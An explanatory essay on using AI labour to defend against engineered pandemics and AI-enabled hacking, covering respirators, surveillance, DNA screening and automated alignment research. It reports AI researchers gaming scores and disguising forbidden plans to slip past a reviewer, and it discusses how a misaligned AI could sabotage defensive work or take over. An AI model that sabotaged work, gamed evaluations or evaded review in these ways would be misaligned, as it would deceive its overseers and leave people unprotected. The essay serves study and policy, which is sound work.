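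According to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". The United States, Britain, Germany and France have all cut funding for international health and research. The United States also closed Project NextGen, which developed better Covid-19 vaccines, and a group of research centres for antiviral drugs. Treatments are in the worst position. Most candidates are stuck at an early stage, and several have been abandoned. There has been progress in Africa, which now has nine medicines regulators that meet a high World Health Organization standard and several new vaccine factories.

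The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat expects AI to speed up vaccine design, the search for new uses of old drugs, and disease surveillance. But most of the obstacles it describes are in other areas. Developers of tests struggle to get samples of new pathogens, regulators in different countries have different requirements, companies see little profit in preparing for a disease that may never come, and some people refuse vaccines. In January, governments were still negotiating the rules for sharing pathogens under the World Health Organization's new pandemic agreement. The agreement itself had taken nearly three years to negotiate, and a better vaccine design would not have shortened those talks.

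Even a vaccine within 100 days might come too late. Snyder-Beattie says that the omicron variant of Covid-19 infected about 80% of China's population within six weeks. If a new disease spread that fast from the day someone recognised it, a vaccine on day 100 would come about eight weeks after most people had caught it. Prototype vaccines help only if the pathogen belongs to a family that researchers prepared for, and someone who engineers a pathogen can choose one from another family.

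### Protection that needs no knowledge of the pathogen

Filtering masks, air filters in buildings and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. None of them needs a genome, a design or a clinical trial during the outbreak, so people can produce them years in advance.

Snyder-Beattie built a plan on this idea and published it in October 2025 as *The Four Pillars*. The pillars are protective equipment, germ-free buildings, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. He expects the world will need medical countermeasures to end a truly terrible pandemic. The first three pillars keep people alive and essential services running until then, and he thinks they could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

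He gives these approximate figures for protective equipment. A protection factor of 100 means the wearer breathes in a hundredth of the particles in the surrounding air.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price each | Cost per person per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Reusable rubber or silicone respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
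| Respirator with a powered fan | 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |

The reusable respirator offers the best combination of price and protection. A wearer can use the same filters for six months, and the respirator lasts ten to twenty years in storage. If it also filters exhaled air, two wearers who meet have a combined protection factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks that might be enough to stop any disease that spreads through people's breath.

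Snyder-Beattie would give respirators to the people who have to leave home to run power plants, waterworks and hospitals. Estimates of the number of these workers in the United States range from 12 million to 45 million. He wants to stockpile 30 million respirators by the end of 2027 for under $500 million, which allows about $17 each. At $50 each, roughly what Wiblin paid for his own, they would cost $1.5 billion. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that cheaper silicone, a simpler design and larger orders can bring the price down to $10.

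The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* puts the US national stockpile at about 540 million N95 masks in 2022. If 50 million essential workers each used one a day, the stockpile would last less than 11 days. Protecting those workers for six months would take about nine billion masks, or 50 million reusable respirators.

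A factory can make respirators faster than a government can decide to buy them. *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy*, a campaign outline from BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and biosecurity, allows two to three years to persuade a single government to commit to a good stockpile. That is longer than the 12 months Cotra fears defenders may have, which supports her advice to build stockpiles before the crunch. She told 80,000 Hours that by then robots might do much of the work of making protective equipment and clean rooms. If the robots arrive in time, starting late would do less harm, but a stockpile bought now would help even if they don't. In his August 2025 interview, Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large order, from the US Department of Defense.

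Ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air would take longer to install. Snyder-Beattie supports them but doesn't think they could be everywhere within two years. For an emergency he is more interested in materials that already exist in bulk. One is triethylene glycol, which is used in natural gas processing. Its vapour kills airborne germs and appears safe to breathe. It can reduce germs by a factor of 10,000 in a sealed room, but he expects a factor of about 30 in a real building, where fresh air keeps replacing the treated air. He also suggests that many households could push outside air through filters made from their own insulation, since about 60% of American houses have a strong enough fan.

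He describes much of this work as "on paper", and it needs testing. He would spend $5 million to $10 million a year to find out which methods work and write a guide that ordinary people could follow within two weeks. AI could help with this right away, because a chatbot could look at photographs of someone's house and explain how to seal it.

Masks have practical problems too. Health workers dislike reusable respirators, which muffle speech and collect moisture, and a beard can break the seal. Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one for a full working week. People also have to take them off to eat and sleep. A mask with a protection factor of 100, worn for 90% of a person's exposure, reduces the total amount they inhale only about ninefold, by the same arithmetic that limits Buterin's air filters. During Covid-19 many people wore masks badly or not at all. Snyder-Beattie expects people to be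 far more careful with a disease that kills almost everyone who catches it. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't cover diseases that are severe but much less deadly.

The hardest case he considers is mirror bacteria, which might live in soil and dust and infect crops as well as people. Masks alone would not be enough, because nowhere outdoors would be safe. He admits that the plan could also fail if the pandemic coincided with a nuclear war, or if a hostile AI added cyberattacks and drones.

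### Noticing a silent outbreak

Masks are useless if nobody knows to wear them. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, because people usually feel well for eight to ten years after infection. An airborne disease that behaved the same way could reach most of the world unnoticed.

Doctors normally find a new disease when patients turn up with strange symptoms. The alternative is metagenomic sequencing, reading all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and looking for anything unusual. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, funded by Open Philanthropy, does this at more than 20 sites in the United States. In one city in Missouri it found as much influenza C, a type that doctors rarely test for, as ordinary influenza A. In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of the year the Observatory could detect a new pathogen once 1% of a population had caught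 it. He considered that quite late and wanted to reach 0.1%, at a cost of up to $100 million a year.

The time gained by detecting a disease earlier depends on how fast it spreads. If infections double every three days, they go from 0.1% of the population to half of it in about 27 days, and from 1% to half in about 17, so detecting the disease at 0.1% instead of 1% gains ten days. Wiblin pointed out that this requires roughly ten times as much sequencing. For a slow disease whose cases double every month, the same tenfold improvement gains 100 days, enough to meet the 100 Days Mission's target if everything else worked.

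AI should help pick out a dangerous sequence among millions of harmless ones. An attacker could use AI to disguise a virus, but Snyder-Beattie argues that checking whether something is dangerous ought to be easier than creating it. This is plausible but far from proven. AI screening also only helps if someone has collected the sample.

### A weakness that AI exposed and then helped to fix

Companies that make DNA to order check each order against lists of known dangerous sequences, to stop people from buying the parts of a pathogen. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes DNA synthesis as a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material.

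Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested these checks in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025). They used AI to generate altered versions of dangerous proteins, and thousands got past the screening software. They then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to update the software (summary in *The Paraphrase Project*). The updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon, writing for the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

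Microsoft researchers led the work, which began in late 2023, and the companies had updated their software before the results were published. The repair therefore took less than two years. It needed no clinical trials or factories, and only a small number of companies had to install it. Still, if the whole process took most of that time, a similar problem discovered at the start of a 12-month crunch would have remained open throughout. The team kept its findings secret until the updates were in place, so defenders could use their head start to fix the problem before it became public.

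The updated software still missed 3% of the most dangerous sequences, although nobody knows whether the proteins would work outside a computer. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that the software screens for known proteins of concern, and that predicting the danger of entirely new ones is a significant challenge for the future. Screening also can't stop orders placed with companies that don't screen. It is up to governments to persuade or compel those companies to do so, and Snyder-Beattie's team funds work on such rules.

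### How much AI helps the attacker

Attackers face slow steps too, because they have to do fiddly laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with this work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with certain safety filters switched off.

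Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These successes are too few to rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success, or that it cut it to a quarter. But the AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

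Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. By the end, those who had AI thought it less useful than they had at the start, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped. So the trial is fairly good evidence against the claim that the models of 2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist in two months. It is much weaker evidence about what people could do with training, more time or the models of 2026.

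Anthropic's own assessment is more worrying. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the model used in Project Glasswing, it wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It did not think the model had crossed its threshold for helping people create novel biological or chemical weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because a well-resourced group already has people who can do the laboratory work and may mainly lack expert advice. An AI company has some interest in making its models sound powerful, but also good reason not to admit they are dangerous.

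Nobody can measure the resulting risk directly, so in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to forecast the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths (*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). The last column extends their median answers to ten years, assuming that the risk stays constant.

| Situation | Forecast risk per year | Implied risk over ten years |
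|---|---|---|
| Before AI reaches expert level | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a team of expert virologists on a test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts expected compulsory screening of DNA orders and restrictions on the AI models, including keeping their weights private, to remove almost all the added risk. Neither safeguard involves new medicine. An open-weight model of the same ability would undo the restrictions on models.

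These forecasts are opinions about an event with almost no track record, and the median does not show how widely the experts disagreed. Most of them also thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by the time the institute published. The forecasts predate both Mythos 5 and the results of the novice trial, which suggest that a model can do well on a virology test without being much help to beginners in a laboratory.

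### Whether biology will go on favouring attack

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology currently favours the attacker. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people, and are rarely quick enough. Of the five steps of a defence, production and distribution took longest for the Covid-19 vaccines, but a pathogen reproduces and spreads without the attacker's help. The attacker doesn't need a clinical trial either. Amodei thinks technology might one day shift the advantage to defence, but that prevention has to be the main protection until then.

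The costs look just as bad for defenders. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent more than $1 billion on smallpox vaccine. Snyder-Beattie compares this with the roughly $100,000 a researcher needed to make a related virus, a ratio of 10,000 to one in the attacker's favour. Adding a good deal to the attacker's costs for expertise and getting past screening still leaves a ratio of about 1,000 to one.

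He still thinks the defender can win, because defence is expensive but not impossible. Someone who can release a poison into a box will probably kill the person inside, whatever the defender does. But if ten people sit in ten connected boxes and the attacker can reach only the first, the defender can protect the others by putting up walls between the boxes. A pathogen can't plan a way around a wall, and it is so small that heat, light or a filter can destroy or stop it. He therefore has more confidence in masks and clean rooms than in vaccines, which depend on an immune system that attackers can study and learn to defeat.

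In the longer run he hopes for medicines that work just as generally. His "wrench hypothesis", which he admits is speculative, is that anything that reproduces has to take in molecules from outside and process them with delicate machinery, so some molecule should always be able to jam it, as antibiotics do with bacteria. He adds that the defender moves second and can design ten such molecules against one pathogen. Defenders would need AI to identify the machinery, design the molecules and rule out those that harm people. Someone would then have to manufacture and test them, and he doesn't believe the medicines could be ready within two and a half years.

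Prevention has had at least one apparent success that needed no technology. Many of the scientists who once wanted to build mirror bacteria now lead the effort to prevent their creation. Snyder-Beattie guesses that this has cut the danger by a factor of two to four. Building such an organism would cost an estimated $500 million, over a hundred times the yearly weapons budget of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Snyder-Beattie worries that AI will steadily lower that barrier, particularly if scientists keep developing the components and stop just short of the complete organism.

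## Whether AI labour would go to defence and could be relied on

Snyder-Beattie hopes AI will help design medicines that work against almost any pathogen. But the owner of such an AI might use it to design the next AI instead, or a product that sells better.

Cotra's plan therefore depends on several conditions besides a long enough window. AI has to become good at defensive work before it becomes dangerous, or at about the same time, and developers have to move AI labour from improving AI to protecting people. Outsiders such as foundations have to be able to buy AI labour and computing power, and organisations have to decide quickly to use them. The AI also must not undermine the work.

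### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller theory of such a plan in *AI for AI safety* (2025). He compares a developer's capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built) with its safety range (the most powerful AI it knows how to make safe). The danger begins when the frontier passes the safety range.

AI capability and safety can each grow through a feedback loop. In the capability loop, AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build the next. In the safety loop, people make stronger AI safe with the help of AI they can already use safely, and can then use the stronger AI in the same way. Carlsmith's safety loop includes alignment research, which tries to give AI the goals its developers intend, as well as secure software, biodefence, risk forecasting and help with negotiating agreements. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or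 help people restrain it.

A toy model shows how much depends on the division of labour. Suppose a unit of AI labour raises the frontier by one point if it goes to capability, or the safety range by b points if it goes to safety. If a share x of the labour goes to safety, the safety range keeps up with the frontier when

b × x ≥ 1 − x, or b ≥ (1 − x) / x.

If half the labour goes to safety, safety work only needs to be as productive as capability work for the safety range to keep up with the frontier. At 12%, a unit of safety work has to achieve about seven times as much as a unit of capability work, and at 6% about 16 times as much. These ratios don't depend on the total amount of labour. If the share is too low, ten times as much labour makes the frontier pass the safety range ten times sooner.

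A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that an AI's safety depends on much more than its capability, and that survival depends on every developer's frontier and safety range. If four developers each have an independent 90% chance of staying within their safety range, the chance that all four do is 66%. Carlsmith answered that he had mentioned such complications and preferred a simple model.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. He accepts that it may not exist, or may be too brief to use. Some people reject the approach because they think AI labour will be unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think humans would need enhanced intelligence to make that progress.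 Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it.

### Which abilities arrive first

Carlsmith worries that AI may learn to speed up capability research long before it can do much for safety. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she expects AI to be less useful the further a task is from programming and machine-learning research. Her friends in machine-learning research already get far more help from AI than she gets with grant decisions and emails. Much safety research is also machine-learning research, so it should speed up early. Moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design may lag well behind.

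Developers could change this order. AI in a crunch period is, by definition, good at improving AI, so Cotra suggests using it to train systems for neglected work such as biodefence, though this training would take up part of the period.

AI already helps with some defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Claude helps staff at the World Health Organization's Africa office write reports on an outbreak of a rare strain of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each report used to take them as much as a day and now takes less than an hour. The company also says defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic chose these examples itself, and both concern the early steps of a defence, which still requires people to treat the patients and repair the software.

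### Automated alignment research in 2026

The evidence is better for alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ten problems that involved reducing bad behaviours in small open-weight models. These behaviours included deception, revealing private information and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the score to choose its next attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.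 Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

They measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

According to Anthropic, the AI researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. For example, a model that improves from 40% to 85% has closed 75% of its gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. The researchers' methods also worked on tests they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

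For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of searching.

The conditions favoured the AI. The humans had a single attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, the AI closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic also says the AI's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they think researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers.

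The cost may matter more for Cotra's plan than who won. Five AI researchers working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips used for training. One person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. Starting the AI from a human idea also did not improve its results. A shortage of experts need not hold defenders back on problems like these.

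Cotra hopes each generation of AI will help to manage the next, and Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores. The two models are also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index, so the result is only weak evidence about whether an AI could manage a vastly more capable one.

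All these experiments needed a test to score against, and nobody has written tests for failures that are new or very rare. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. If each trial took 48 hours instead of 30 minutes, five AI researchers could finish only five trials in that time. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where success is easier to see.

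### How much labour developers would redirect

Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that developers won't redirect much AI labour to defence. In her example, a company has AI labour equal to 100,000 very smart people, but only 100 of them work on safety. That may be more safety researchers than the company has ever had, but it is 0.1% of the total. In the toy model, their work would have to be 999 times as productive as capability work to keep up.

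Her reason is that a company moving labour to protection risks falling behind rivals that keep theirs on capability. Wiblin had expected her to name the difficulty of alignment itself, which she considers a possible but less likely cause of failure.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) included data on how the company divides its computing power. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, about 6% of the computing power used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

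Both shares are far above 0.1%, and the higher share for AI-run research is mildly encouraging. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. But the figures cover one week, come from the company itself and measure computing power instead of labour. They also predate the kind of crunch Cotra describes, when the pressure to race would be greatest.

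Much less is known about other companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that AI companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computing power. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* estimates the share of safety work among the companies' publications, using an AI model to classify the titles. That share could differ a good deal from the share of staff time and computing power that the companies devote to safety.

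Public commitments were also weak. According to Wiblin, no company had promised to redirect a particular share of its AI labour to defence during the crunch period when Cotra gave her interview in October 2025. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave no company more than a D for its handling of existential risk. The institute judged that none had a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control. It has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it is not a neutral judge.

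Wiblin suggested that companies could sign a contract to use half their computing power for safety, so that none would lose ground to the others. Cotra thought this would probably break antitrust law. A government could require this split instead, but regulators would need deep technical knowledge to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

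Cotra would prefer companies to increase the share steadily as AI improves, since large companies are bad at sudden changes. Three doublings would raise it from 6% to 48%.

### Buying AI labour from outside

If developers don't redirect enough of their own AI labour to defence, foundations and governments could try to buy some. Cotra said that more than 80% of grant money at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for people's salaries. She thought that in a few years most of it might need to pay for AI.

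A company far ahead of its rivals might refuse to sell its best system, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Or it might charge more than outsiders could afford, because it could use the same computing power to build better AI. Cotra guesses that the leading companies will be within a month of each other when the crunch period starts, and will have to keep selling to satisfy their investors.

She is much less sure what happens after that, because faster growth can widen the gaps. If capability doubles every year, a company one month behind has about 94% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the same delay leaves the company with half.

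Competition could therefore both help and hurt the plan. Close rivals make it harder for a developer to move its own labour to safety, but they also make the developer more likely to sell AI to outsiders who would use it for defence. A developer with a long lead could do more safety work but would have more reason to keep its AI secret. Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to a restricted model, but Anthropic decided which defenders got it.

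Foundations can prepare for high computing prices by investing in AI chipmakers, whose shares would probably rise with those prices. They could also own chips and rent them out until the crunch, though they would need a developer's agreement to run its latest model on them. Foundations may have plenty of chips to compete for, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier developers.

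Matching the developers' budgets would be much harder. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A foundation that spent $1 billion on AI labour would match about nine days of that spending. One of Cotra's grant programmes came to $25 million, which would match less than six hours. It funded tests of what AI agents can do, which help people see danger coming but don't protect anyone directly.

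Governments have paid for some defensive AI, such as DARPA's contest for systems that patch software. But several have cut the pandemic research that defensive AI would build on. Cotra also expects most buyers to want ordinary products and services from AI rather than defence, just as society spends little of its income on biodefence today.

### Deciding in time

Wiblin could imagine running a foundation and dithering, because if it spent $10 billion on a false alarm, it would have nothing left for a real one. But a foundation that took four months to decide would lose a third of a 12-month window.

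Cotra proposes starting early and building up. A foundation could regularly test whether AI can do its grantees' work, track its AI spending separately, and check whether AI's share of its budget is rising as fast as AI is improving. It would then have some experience when it had to make a much larger decision.

This would be easiest if AI could also do the foundation's own work. Open Philanthropy's AI team of 45 might then be able to do the work of 1,000 people, and its staff would see every day how useful AI had become. Cotra is more worried that AI will be excellent at mathematics and technical safety research but still make horrible mistakes in grantmaking. A small human team would then have to commit billions without much first-hand evidence that it was the right time.

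Governments may be slower still, because many small rules make it harder for them to adopt AI. Cotra fears that regulators will have much slower tools than the companies they regulate. AI might quickly draft an agreement between the United States and China, but officials would still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it.

Companies can move faster when they want to, as Anthropic did when it expanded Project Glasswing within eight weeks. But that meant giving more customers access to an existing model, which is a much easier decision than giving up a lead over competitors.

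### An AI with reasons to spoil the work

An AI can do unreliable safety research without meaning any harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tasks that have no clear measure of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is estimating how likely it is that the next AI will secretly work against its developers. If the estimate depends on 20 findings, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 36%. Researchers could conclude that a dangerous AI was safe even though no AI had tried to deceive them. Bowkis and colleagues also expect mistakes in AI research to be harder to spot than those in human research.

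A misaligned AI would have reasons to do the work badly. Wiblin thought this mattered most for alignment research, and that it was easier to see how AI could help with other problems. Cotra disagreed, arguing that an AI that wanted power might want to be able to threaten people with a biological weapon later. Good masks, sensors and vaccines would weaken that threat, so the AI would have an incentive to do a bad job on them too. It might also sabotage tools that help people reason, because clearer thinking could lead them to notice that it was misaligned.

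Such an AI could sabotage safety work and still do excellent work on improving AI, which Carlsmith calls "differential sabotage". In the toy model, this lowers b. If sabotage made safety work half as productive as capability work, two thirds of all labour would have to go to safety for it to keep up. People might also mistake the sabotage for ordinary weakness, since they already expect AI to be better at programming than at biology. Tests might not reveal it either, since a sensor designed to miss certain viruses might pass every test that anyone thought to run.

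Developers can check an AI's work before relying on it, but Cotra points out that checking everything slows the work down, while checking too little could give the AI a chance to take over. She is fairly optimistic that people can get useful work from early systems they don't fully trust. If they can't, she hopes the companies would have to say so publicly, which might persuade the world to slow down. People would then have more time to build defences, but without AI's help.

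In the automated alignment study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the AI resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods they reported as best came from cheating.

These AIs seem to have cheated to get higher scores, which is different from spoiling a defence to keep a weapon useful. Chen and colleagues also say the AIs were not trying hard to avoid detection. An AI that did try might be caught less often, so 2.4% is not a good guide to how often a misaligned AI would sabotage its work.

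## How long the window is and whether it can be lengthened

AI labour can strengthen a defence only while there is time to use it, and that time has two limits. The first is the defenders' head start, which runs from the day they get a new capability to the day most attackers have it too, and restarts with each new capability. The second is the crunch period, which ends when AI becomes too powerful or too widespread to contain. Defenders could stay ahead of hackers for years and still run out of time before the crunch period ends.

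### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the head start an "adaptation buffer". This is the time between when the best models gain a capability and when anyone can get a model that has it. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner's argument rests on two cost trends. Training the best model of the day costs more every year, so only a few companies can do it, but reproducing any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A government that wants to control the most advanced AI can therefore watch a few enormous data centres. To keep a fixed ability out of reach, such as helping a beginner make smallpox, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. Toner compares this to a world where an atomic bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would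 end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She thought an ability that needed a world-class computing cluster could often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, gives an August 2025 estimate of a year or less.

Toner therefore considers permanent restrictions both ineffective and a threat to freedom, but she supports short delays. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release by months or years. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start before the capability exists. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper called for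 more work on reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread.

Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not be optimistic. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools, but no experience with machines more capable than humans.

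### How far behind open-weight models are

The head start that Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders shrank in stages. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had some similar abilities, on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests and ban users, but once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

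The lag of open-weight models is therefore the best available measure of the buffer. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model released on 20 April, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. But the uncertainty range for Kimi's score ran from 148 to 159, so on this score alone, the lag could be anywhere from about zero to more than eight months.

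In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it is based on few simulations.

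| Source and measure | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the buffer is shrinking, but Epoch AI's October figure for hacking is at the top of AISI's July range, so the trend is unclear. *How far behind are open models?* argues that public tests understate the general lag by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, though, and some private tests may have run the open models on outside services that made them perform worse.

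In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). That lag, counted from Mythos Preview's announcement, would put an open-weight equivalent between September and November. But AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured could not be used to predict when open models would reproduce Mythos Preview's jump in ability.

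Later tests disagree about how close open-weight models have come to the leading closed ones. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model they had tried, was far behind the leading American models at turning flaws into attacks (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. But when the testing company Vals had models follow multi-step instructions in simulated company networks, a DeepSeek open-weight model completed 73% of the tasks on average, against 81% for Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to trusted partners (The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*). An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model. Both results could be right, because following instructions is easier than inventing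 a new attack. The buffer may be nearly gone for routine break-ins while several months remain for the hardest attacks.

All of these numbers concern software or general ability, and AISI says its results support no conclusions about other fields. A buffer of four to seven months would leave ample time for a patch that takes two weeks, but far too little to stockpile respirators if governments began arguing about the stockpile only when the buffer started.

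### How fast hacking ability grows

AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that the best models can finish with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. At the first rate, tasks become about 2.8 times as long in a year, and at the second about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

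AISI doesn't know whether those two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its test provides little evidence either way, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The tasks also have no defenders fighting back. But AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, which makes the results comparable but understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

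Open models are fewer months behind the leading ones than they used to be, but the gap in ability has hardly changed because ability is growing faster. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long as the leader can. With the older doubling time of eight months and the older lag of six to ten months, the range is 42% to 59%. A defender who runs the latest model against attackers with open ones may therefore be about as far ahead as before. But a hospital that needs six months to replace a vulnerable system is worse off, because open models will sooner be able to carry out the attacks that the leading models can carry out today.

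Forecasting is one of Toner's ways to lengthen the buffer, so it also matters whether anyone could have seen the jump coming. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that Mythos was roughly on trend. Early in 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a test of software repair would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year or so. Leading models reached about 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos reached 93%. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies fund, and "on trend" is a convenient message for its members. AISI's measure is also closer to what defenders need to know. Still, his account is compatible with AISI's, because people could have predicted the direction well before April even if the size of the step was a surprise.

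Meserole also described how followers can shorten the buffer through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards. Releasing a closed model to the public can therefore help others build an open rival.

### A forecast that came due in October

In May 2026 Lee Klarich, the chief technology officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated that organisations had "a narrow three-to-five-month window" to get ahead of attackers before AI-driven exploits started to become the norm (R&D World). His team had been testing Mythos and an OpenAI model for hacking. His company sells protection against such attacks, so it profits when customers feel rushed.

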